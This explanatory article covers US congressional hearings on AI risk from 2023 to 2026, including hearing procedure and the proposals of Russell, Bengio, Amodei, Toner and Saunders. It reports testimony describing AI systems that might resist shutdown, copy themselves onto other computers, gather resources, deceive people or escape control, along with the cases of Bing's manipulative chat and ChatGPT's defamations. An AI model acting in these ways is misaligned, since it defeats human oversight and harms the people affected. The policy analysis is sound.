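# Congressional testimony by AI safety researchers and former frontier-lab employees, 2023 to 2026

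## How does a congressional hearing work, and who has testified on AI risk?

Since 2023, US congressional committees have held public hearings on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The witnesses have included university researchers, the heads of frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models) and people who left those companies. Many warned that AI might cause severe harm, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by reaching a point where nobody could correct it or shut it down, which the field calls loss of control. Many also asked Congress to act, for instance by requiring developers to get a licence or let outsiders test their models. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no law regulating frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time.

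Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and each leaves most of its detailed work to committees and their subcommittees. A hearing is a formal session, normally open to the public, where one of these panels questions witnesses and keeps a record. Senators use the questioning to clarify witnesses' claims, build a public record and gather information for later action, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Hearings differ from closed briefings, such as the nine on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of what was said in those briefings.

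### From invitation to printed record

The chair of the committee, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject and most of the witnesses. House rules normally require the chair to announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). Minority-party members of a House committee may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask the chair before it ends. They rarely need to use this rule, because in the vast majority of hearings the majority party agrees to invite minority witnesses after some negotiation (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015). Senate rules give the minority a similar right.

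Even so, the chair sets the day, arranges the panels and decides whether witnesses take an oath. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes in an update of the same guide that a committee may also refuse to hear minority witnesses who stray from the announced subject. Elections therefore decide which party controls the subject. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the chairs and the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

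Each witness files written testimony before appearing. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* require it at least one day ahead, unless the chair and the ranking member (the committee's senior minority-party member) agree to waive the deadline. Individual committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead and seldom limit its length. House committees must ask for advance statements "to the greatest extent practicable".

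The chair and usually a few other members make opening remarks, and then each witness speaks for about five minutes. At a House Science Committee hearing on AI in June 2023, the chair, Frank Lucas, gave five witnesses five minutes each, starting with Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Witnesses only have time to summarise their written statements, which are the better source for exactly what they proposed. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of a July 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's spoken statement takes up about one page and his written one fourteen.

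Members then take turns asking questions. House rules give each member five minutes per witness. The chair usually alternates between the parties in order of seniority, though some chairs call on members in order of arrival. A House committee can also agree to longer questioning, up to an hour, if it splits the time equally between the parties. The Senate has no limit that applies to all its committees, but several have adopted a five-minute limit. Committee staff often draft the questions.

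Attendance can be low because House committees need only two members present to take testimony, and most Senate committees need only one. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended in July 2023. A warning can therefore enter the hearing record even if few legislators are there to hear it.

After a hearing, senators often send witnesses further written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee can print the answers in the hearing record. A Senate committee must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. The bound volume takes longer, and the one for the July 2023 hearing is dated 2024. Along with the statements and questioning, it includes a newspaper article that Senator Josh Hawley, then the ranking member, submitted.

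### Subpoenas, oaths and the penalties for lying

Committees normally invite witnesses, who may decline. In September 2026 Hawley, by then a subcommittee chair, held a Senate hearing on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He said that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing went ahead with five other witnesses.

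A committee can issue a subpoena ordering an unwilling witness to appear or hand over documents. Wilfully ignoring a valid subpoena is a misdemeanour, and Congress made it a crime in 1857, according to a short Congressional Research Service guide to contempt of Congress. The choice between an invitation and a subpoena matters for AI because a few private companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models, and their executives can decline an invitation.

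Any senator may administer an oath to witnesses, but most committees rarely do so at hearings about legislation and reserve oaths for investigations and confirmation hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee uses them more widely. At a July 2023 hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the three witnesses to stand and swear "in accordance with the custom of our Committee".

Lying to Congress can be a crime with or without an oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes two main statutes, each with a maximum of five years in prison in ordinary cases. The general false-statements law, section 1001 of Title 18 of the federal code, applies to unsworn statements too. In Congress, its text covers only certain matters, chiefly administrative ones and the "investigations and reviews" of committees and similar bodies, though the guide lists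 congressional hearings among the settings covered. The general perjury law, section 1621, applies only to people who have sworn to tell the truth or signed a statement under penalty of perjury. Under either law, the false statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the body that hears it, and the speaker must have known it was false. A separate law forbids intimidating a committee witness, according to a note in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

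These laws have a limited effect on testimony about AI risk because so much of it consists of forecasts. Perjury means swearing to something one does not believe, so a witness who sincerely predicts that AI will replace human researchers within two years commits no crime if the prediction turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court has also ruled that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury. The laws are a stronger deterrent when a witness describes facts, such as what a company's tests showed or what its managers knew.

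### From a hearing to a law

A hearing cannot pass legislation, and it can end without a vote, a draft or a plan. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the September 2026 session "closed without agreement on next steps". For a witness's request to become law, a member has to write it into a bill and introduce it. The bill then normally goes to a committee, which may hold a hearing on it or take no action, and most bills get no further.

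If the chair wants to advance the bill, the committee holds a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on it. House rules are stricter for markups than for hearings. The chair must publish the text at least 24 hours in advance, no member may vote on another's behalf, and a majority of the committee must be present to send the bill to the full House. Chamber leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor, where all members can vote. In the Senate, opponents can usually prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

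Bills also expire if they do not become law before the two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors then have to introduce them again. Members often avoid this delay by attaching a measure to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members pressed that month for stricter controls on AI chip exports in the yearly defence bill. Witnesses' testimony is not binding, and they have no formal part in these later steps, though they can advise staff or lobby as other citizens can.

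### Who testifies, and what they can know

Witnesses on AI risk fall roughly into three groups that see different parts of the industry: outside researchers, current heads or staff of AI companies, and former employees or board members.

Outside researchers work at universities, research institutes and nonprofits. They can compare companies and say, without asking an employer's permission, how well the field understands a problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page lists two of them, Bengio and Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, as witnesses for July 2023. Their weak point is access to unreleased models. Chris Painter, a witness in 2026, leads Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. A group like his can examine an unreleased model closely only if the developer allows it or a law requires the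 developer to.

People who run or work for the companies already have that access. They know about models still in training, the results of internal safety tests and what the company plans to build next. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified beside Bengio and Russell, he could draw on six months of his company's research into the misuse of biology. He also had a business to protect, and no senator could check from the outside what he chose to leave out. Witnesses from industry bodies also belong in this group. The House Homeland Security Committee's page *The AI Security Landscape*, for a June 2026 hearing, lists Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading AI companies set up.

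Former employees and board members know how a company behaved when it had to choose between safety and speed, which neither an outside evaluator nor a published policy can fully show. They can also describe it without risking their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, told senators that he had resigned partly to "speak more freely" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). But their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so by September 2026 his first-hand view of the company was about two years old, in an industry where models change within months. Committees also have to take into account that some former insiders left after a quarrel.

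One person can fit more than one description. Kokotajlo, for example, now runs a research nonprofit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page identifies Helen Toner only by her post at a Georgetown University research centre, although she had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, which is much of the reason her testimony drew interest. House rules partly address this problem by requiring witnesses from outside government to file a curriculum vitae, list related federal grants, federal contracts and foreign payments from the past 36 months, and say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The rules do not require witnesses to disclose shares, which matter a good deal when a witness has worked for a start-up.

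The table below lists the main hearings, which were led by a small number of legislators. Blumenthal chaired the sessions of May 2023, July 2023 and September 2024, with Hawley as ranking member. Hawley led the September 2026 hearing, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists under a subcommittee formally responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

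| Date | Committee | Title | Relevant witnesses and their role at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI; Gary Marcus, professor emeritus, New York University |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science, Space, and Technology | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Jason Matheny, president and chief executive, RAND Corporation |
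| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Stuart Russell, professor, University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, professor, Université de Montréal, and scientific director, Mila; Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Georgetown University, former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, former member of technical staff, OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, former research scientist, Google; David Evan Harris, University of California, Berkeley, former Meta employee |
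| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Jack Clark, co-founder, Anthropic; Mark Beall, president of government affairs, AI Policy Network |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection | The AI Security Landscape | Chris Meserole, executive director, Frontier Model Forum; Sandra Joyce, vice president, Google Threat Intelligence |
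| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Chris Painter, president, METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive, Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director, AI Futures Project, former OpenAI researcher; Paul Ohm, law professor, Georgetown University |

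## What did Russell, Bengio and Amodei ask for in July 2023?

The July hearing followed one on 16 May 2023, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three accepted that AI needed some regulation, but they disagreed about whether the rules should apply to AI models or to the ways people use them.

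Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any effort to build AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Marcus also wanted an agency, and compared its work to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. It would check a system's safety before its developer released it widely, monitor it afterwards and recall it if necessary.

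Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred what IBM called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI that become stricter as the possible harm grows. A tool that screens job applicants and a chatbot that suggests restaurants would face different rules even if both used the same model. But a very capable model might be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, for instance if someone steals it or a customer asks it for help with a weapon.

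Russell, Bengio and Amodei, the witnesses on 25 July, all wanted rules for the models themselves. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal, the chair, called those commitments unenforceable and wanted recommendations specific enough to write into law. He left the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed volume contains no answers. The evidence for the witnesses' positions is therefore their written statements and just over two hours of testimony.

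### Amodei: test models before release

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, false information and breaches of privacy were already present. Within two to three years, AI might become good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. Later, as systems acted with less supervision, people might struggle to control them, which in the extreme case could threaten humanity. He asked senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks because they were severe and close. He thought the later risks were too abstract to write policy for directly, and that dealing with the nearer ones would be good practice for handling them.

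Amodei's forecast depended on how fast AI was improving. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or anywhere from about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Growth in these inputs cannot show when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as solving a problem in a weapons laboratory.

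Amodei had more direct evidence for the biological risk, from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or on Google, and Amodei saw the difficulty of obtaining it as one of the things preventing attacks. In the study, AI systems could supply the missing knowledge for some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk of AI supplying all of it within two to three years unless safeguards were put in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to attempt a large attack.

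Amodei gave the study's findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. His public account omits the number of experts, the steps they tried, how they scored the answers and how well people did without AI. He had good reason to withhold details that might help an attacker, but as a result nobody outside the briefings could check the result or judge how far it supported the forecast.

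Some public evidence also suggested this. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which, within an hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone might produce them. The passage he quoted describes the chatbots' advice, but it does not establish that the students could have followed it or that they could not have found the same information elsewhere.

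Amodei asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, which he described as running from chipmaking machines to chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He said frontier labs, including his own, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal their models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the questioning, he also urged the United States to move chip production home faster. He thought new factories might take five to seven years, and he expected the biological risk to arrive much sooner.

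Amodei mainly asked for compulsory testing and auditing. Each new model would have to pass safety tests before release, and developers would also test it at regular points during training to deal with dangerous abilities early. Outside testers and government security experts would take part. The tests would first cover national security risks, and could later cover bias, child safety, copyright or a model's capacity to escape control. Amodei noted that the White House commitments already included such testing for some companies, but he wanted a law that applied to all models and kept any that failed off the market.

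He admitted that rigorous standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because developers found AI hard to control even when they made safety a priority. He said that such a slowdown might be necessary, but hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to pass.

The third request was for public money to improve the tests. Amodei said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and developers could not easily discover everything a model might do wrong without releasing it to many users, which creates the danger. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the process. He also supported the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would fund research on testing in the public interest. The requests depended on one another. Controls on the supply chain would protect the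 American lead, which would give the country time to impose strict tests on its own companies, and better measurement would make those tests meaningful.

Amodei also raised the obvious objection that someone so worried about AI should not be building it. He replied that the benefits would be enormous if developers could manage the risks, and that if the United States gave up the technology, its adversaries would take it over. He added that the best defences against powerful AI often require powerful AI, and that a company therefore has to work at the frontier to develop them.

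### Bengio: regulate four conditions for harm

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said that recent progress had shortened his estimate of how long AI might take to match people at most mental tasks, from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried most that it might happen within five years, because governments and scientists would probably need longer to prepare. He also expected AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because digital systems can learn from many sources at once and be copied from one computer to another.

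To explain why such systems might be dangerous, he first separates a system's goals from its ability to achieve them. A system can be very good at reaching a goal whatever the goal is, so someone with bad intentions can give a helpful system a harmful task.

Even people with good intentions cannot write down everything they want from an AI system. Bengio compared this to a contract between two companies, which cannot cover every circumstance, so one side can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. He told the senators that nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He said the same problem causes ordinary failures, such as chatbots that insult users and vision systems that are worse at recognising Black people's faces.

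He then argued that this could lead to loss of control. A system with a goal may conclude that it will fail if someone turns it off, and so resist being shut down even though nobody gave it a reason to stay on. People would be able to stop a weak system, but one with superhuman skills in programming and persuasion might copy itself to other computers, make money online and pay people to act for it. Developers usually fix a loophole only after something has gone wrong, and with a superhuman system they might have few chances to correct a mistake.

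The last step is the weakest. Bengio supported it with a series of questions about whether it would be "impossible" for a superhuman system to do these things, and argued that nobody could guarantee that it was. This shows that nobody had proved such systems safe, but not how likely a disaster is. He acknowledged that the most extreme risks were very uncertain, but argued that governments should prepare anyway because the possible harm was so large.

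He then listed four factors that determine how much harm an AI system can do and that governments can influence. Most of his detailed proposals fit under these factors, as follows.

| Factor | What it means | Measures that Bengio proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or change powerful systems, and what duties they have | Licences for companies and people; access to the code and trained models of the most capable systems only for licence holders |
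| Misalignment | Whether a system acts as its operators intend | Safety documents before training, before release and afterwards; independent audits; bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Intellectual power | The quality of a system's algorithms and the amount of computing power and data behind it | Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power; records of training data; ethics reviews of research that might bring rapid advances |
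| Scope of action | What a system can do in the world, directly or through people | Limits on its use of the internet and other tools; screening for dangerous requests; identity checks for social media and email accounts |

Bengio also proposed strict rules or bans on developing highly advanced AI with methods known to produce unintended goals, until there was clear evidence that it was safe. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. It is hard to tell how broadly he meant the proposal to apply, because developers already used a form of this method. Russell explained in his own statement that ChatGPT's training included reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers.

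Bengio wanted countries to coordinate these rules. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and countries would use trade barriers to press others to comply. An international treaty would create a United Nations agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Because AI changes quickly, he recommended laws that state broad objectives and leave regulators to fill in and update the details. He cited a bill then under discussion in Canada as a model. The most dangerous systems would fall under criminal law.

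Regulation could not stop everyone, so Bengio also asked for research into defences against AI systems that escape control and against people who use AI to do harm. He wanted several highly secure laboratories in different countries to do this work under joint oversight, and he preferred that nonprofits independent of governments run them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said no country should do it alone because a democracy with power over a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, and its partners would then need defences of their own. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and thought some of the research should be secret.

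Bengio asked for at least as much money for safety as the world spends on making AI more capable. He also told Blumenthal that, by his calculations, good regulation might make the appearance of a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He did not show those calculations, and neither his spoken nor his written statement gives the starting probability they would require. The figure is therefore best read as a rough expression of confidence in regulation.

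### Russell: ban unacceptable behaviour and make developers prove compliance

Russell was most concerned that developers did not understand their own products. For most of AI's history, engineers designed each part of a system and could usually predict how it would behave. Training automatically sets the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers in a modern language model, and nobody can explain in detail how the resulting model works.

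Good performance can therefore be misleading. Russell's research group had studied programs for the board game Go that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent. A model might similarly do well in familiar situations and fail in new ones.

He also argued that language models might acquire goals that nobody chose for them. They learn to imitate human writing, and people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument or selling something. A model that imitates the writing may also learn to pursue the purpose. His example was an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages urging a journalist to leave his wife. He described models forming goals only as a possibility, and pointed out that researchers had no way to find out what those goals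 were.

More capable systems would make the problem worse. A system with a badly specified goal might gather resources, prevent people from interfering or deceive them. Russell was less certain than Amodei about the timing. He believed that larger language models alone would probably not produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect), and that researchers still needed breakthroughs in giving systems a consistent picture of the world, in building up knowledge and in planning over long periods. But he warned against assuming that these breakthroughs were far off, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

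Russell said that nobody could yet write a rule that would prohibit only the AI systems that might cause human extinction, or prescribe a safe design as regulators do for nuclear power stations. He therefore proposed a short list of things that no system may do, but warned that a system that complied might still be dangerous. Systems would be forbidden to copy themselves, break into other computers, help anyone make biological or chemical weapons, defame real people or reveal secrets from their training data. Developers would also have to build in a reliable way to shut down a system and any copies, and use it if the system did something such as replicating.

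Developers would have to take any system that broke these rules off the market immediately, and might be fined. They would carry the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. If a company could not show that its system met the criteria, Russell said, "so be it". He also rejected the excuse that language models have no notion of truth.

Applied literally, the rule would have required OpenAI to take ChatGPT off the market until the company could show that the chatbot would not make false accusations again. Russell's examples include ChatGPT falsely accusing a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes.

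He thought this pressure would do more for safety than public funding alone. Eight organisations had raised $20 billion for AGI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, for the same period. No government agency could match that. But he argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record that a company at risk of losing its product would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how the product works.

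Russell also wanted licences for AI providers and a register of their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs. He did not expect this to be a heavy burden, noting that some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States each year even though restaurants there need about ten kinds of permit. A new agency would run the system. He argued that it would also bring AI expertise into government, update rules faster than Congress could and represent the country in international talks. His other requests included a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, access to company data for researchers and an international coordinating body.

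None of this would stop criminals from running unsafe AI on their own computers, so Russell suggested changing the hardware. Today's computers run any program that hasn't been identified as harmful, but future chips could be designed to run only programs that come with proof that they are safe. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments might be able to enforce such a requirement, although Russell admitted that it would be "a huge lift".

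### Where the three disagreed

Amodei and Russell agreed that existing tests were poor, but they drew different conclusions. Amodei wanted to make testing compulsory immediately and improve it as the science advanced. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he compared AI regulators to people inspecting aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, who know little about why planes crash and need a system they can update as they learn. He expected at least one model to pass its tests and then prove unsafe, so he also supported recalls.

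Russell had much less confidence in the industry's methods. He called two of the main ways of making models safer "highly porous". One was constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to train its models to follow written principles. He preferred mathematical guarantees. Bengio's position was closer to Russell's, since he wanted to ban powerful systems whose developers could not make a convincing case for their safety.

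Both approaches have a serious weakness. Amodei's could approve a dangerous model if the tests missed the danger. Russell's list of banned behaviour does not require anyone to predict which models are dangerous, but a recall happens after a system has broken the rules, which may be too late if the violation is a biological attack. Russell wanted developers to prove safety before release, but he also said the knowledge needed for a full proof did not exist. Until it did, his plan would also have needed something like Amodei's tests.

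They also differed on who should regulate. Russell said there was "no doubt" that the country would need an agency. Bengio wanted a single agency so that the United States could speak to other countries with one voice, and because nobody knew what rules would be necessary in two or three years. Amodei had suggested NIST, but told Hawley that he did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave existing ones more power. He cared more about speed, and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, in case the biological risk arrived then.

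Blumenthal also asked about open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and change it. Bengio took the firmest position, according to Senate Judiciary Committee transcripts. He had long supported open-source software, but he advised the government to stop companies from releasing more large trained models. Training one might cost $100 million, he said, but adapting it for a harmful purpose is very cheap. He wanted the government to define which models were too dangerous to release and to keep updating that definition.

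Amodei thought that the open models released so far posed limited risks and that small and medium-sized ones could remain open. He worried about open models becoming more capable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model, but it loses those options once it publishes the weights. He wanted supporters of open release to show how they would keep safeguards in place, and suggested that large companies releasing expensive models should have different obligations from small developers. Anthropic kept its own models closed, so such rules would have affected its competitors more.

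Russell focused on legal responsibility. He said a warning on the packet would not excuse a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets if a customer made a bomb, and that people who publish models that are easy to misuse should perhaps be liable too. He doubted that restrictions on release would be enough. His written statement describes policing the spread of software as "essentially impossible", so he wanted safety checks in the chips.

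The witnesses also approached China differently. Amodei's plan depended on keeping an American lead over adversaries, and he did not ask for an international body in his written or opening statement. Bengio wanted to develop defences with allies but agree on basic safety rules with China, since a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in any other. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, told Blumenthal that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China. He said most Chinese systems were copies and not nearly as good as those of the leading American companies, though China's government clearly intended to lead the world in AI.

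## What did former employees tell the Senate in September 2024?

Fourteen months after Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified, the same Senate subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders: Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board; William Saunders, who had been a researcher there; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. According to a press release on PublicNow (2024), this was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley had already questioned company executives and now wanted to compare the executives' promises with what insiders had seen.

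### The disputes that led to the hearing

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. Toner, who had voted to remove him, left the board as part of the settlement. She later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had, a remark Hawley quoted at the hearing.

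Several safety researchers then left. Saunders resigned in February 2024. His former manager, Jan Leike, followed in May and joined Anthropic. Leike had helped lead the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to understand and control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote in a public post, which Blumenthal read out, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He thought the company should spend much more effort on security, safety and preparing for its next models.

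According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, Saunders said that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which signers could not tell anyone about. Employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, the stake in the company they had received as part of their pay. After the press reported the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back equity that people had already earned, and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. The company then released most former employees from their promises.

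*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) includes the full text of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that a group of current and former frontier-lab employees published in June 2024. The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

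The letter asked companies to adopt four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with a person's equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. The principles depended on the companies' consent, which is why Saunders asked Congress for legal protection three months later.

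### Toner: competition weakens a company's own limits

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, argued that AGI was a serious goal inside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, but that people in Washington often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy. Many staff at these companies expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some much sooner. ChatGPT's developers saw it as one stage in a decade of steady progress, though the public may have seen it as a sudden leap. Toner thought that arguments over the definition of AGI distracted from the billions of dollars that companies were spending on machines that could do more and more human work.

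Many of these people also believed that AGI might be extremely dangerous. As evidence, Toner quoted public remarks by Altman, Amodei and two other prominent researchers, and drew on her own contacts in the industry. These sources show that some of the field's leaders held this view, but not how common it was among ordinary staff. Toner said she did not know how soon AI would surpass people or how hard it would be to control.

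Toner then explained why even a well-meaning company might fail to regulate itself. Like Amodei, she considered the science of testing models immature, so a company could not say how much testing was enough. She described existing safety methods, such as training chatbots to avoid certain answers, as temporary fixes that might stop working as models improved. She also said that companies needed billions of dollars from investors and had to look like leaders in the field to attract the best researchers. With no clear safety standard to meet and strong reasons to hurry, a company might set its release date first and then fit in whatever safety work it could, an approach she asked senators to imagine being used for rocket launches.

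When Blumenthal asked for examples, she gave two. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to approve releases that used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. The second example was the launch of GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it. People inside OpenAI later worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments.

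Toner took both examples from press reports because she still had confidentiality obligations to OpenAI and had left before the GPT-4o launch. In the Indian case, Microsoft skipped the approval. That supports her point that a voluntary process has little force, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

Toner proposed six measures that she considered light enough to adopt immediately:

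- **Transparency.** Developers of high-stakes systems would report on their training data, tests, risk management, serious incidents and use of models inside the company. They would also provide safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. As a first step, Congress could write into law the reporting rules that the Commerce Department had just proposed for advanced AI.
- **Research.** Federal agencies would pay for work on measuring AI systems and making them safe.
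- **Independent audits.** Some systems would need an outside audit, and a federal authority would license the auditors. Companies could show confidential information to the auditors without publishing it.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees would have clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing law did not cover.
- **Government expertise.** Agencies would hire technical staff faster. Toner knew several people who wanted these jobs but found the hiring process impossible.
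- **Liability.** Congress would clarify who is responsible when AI causes harm, so that both developers and the companies using their models had a reason to take care. She warned that the law on faulty software was not a promising precedent.

She also wanted Congress to start designing stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced. Her model was the if-then commitment, in which a developer agrees to apply a particular safeguard if a system gains a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary versions.

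These proposals were milder than those of July 2023, when all three witnesses wanted to keep unsafe models off the market. None of Toner's six measures would directly block a release. She argued that lawmakers first needed to know what companies were doing, so that they could notice dangers and respond. The weakness of this approach is that it takes time, and if the shortest forecasts inside the companies were right, Congress might have had only a year or so to learn from the new reports and then pass stricter rules.

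Toner also responded to the objection that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She said China already regulated its own AI companies, faced economic trouble and American limits on its access to chips, and was "far from being poised to overtake the United States". She added that rules can encourage invention, citing the better card security that banks developed after regulators made them pay for credit card fraud. This example counters the claim that regulation always slows progress, though a particular AI rule still might.

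### Saunders: what he saw at OpenAI and what he inferred

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, on the team that became Superalignment. His most specific claim was that, for long periods, security weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He testified under oath but did not say when the weaknesses existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and his written statement included no supporting documents.

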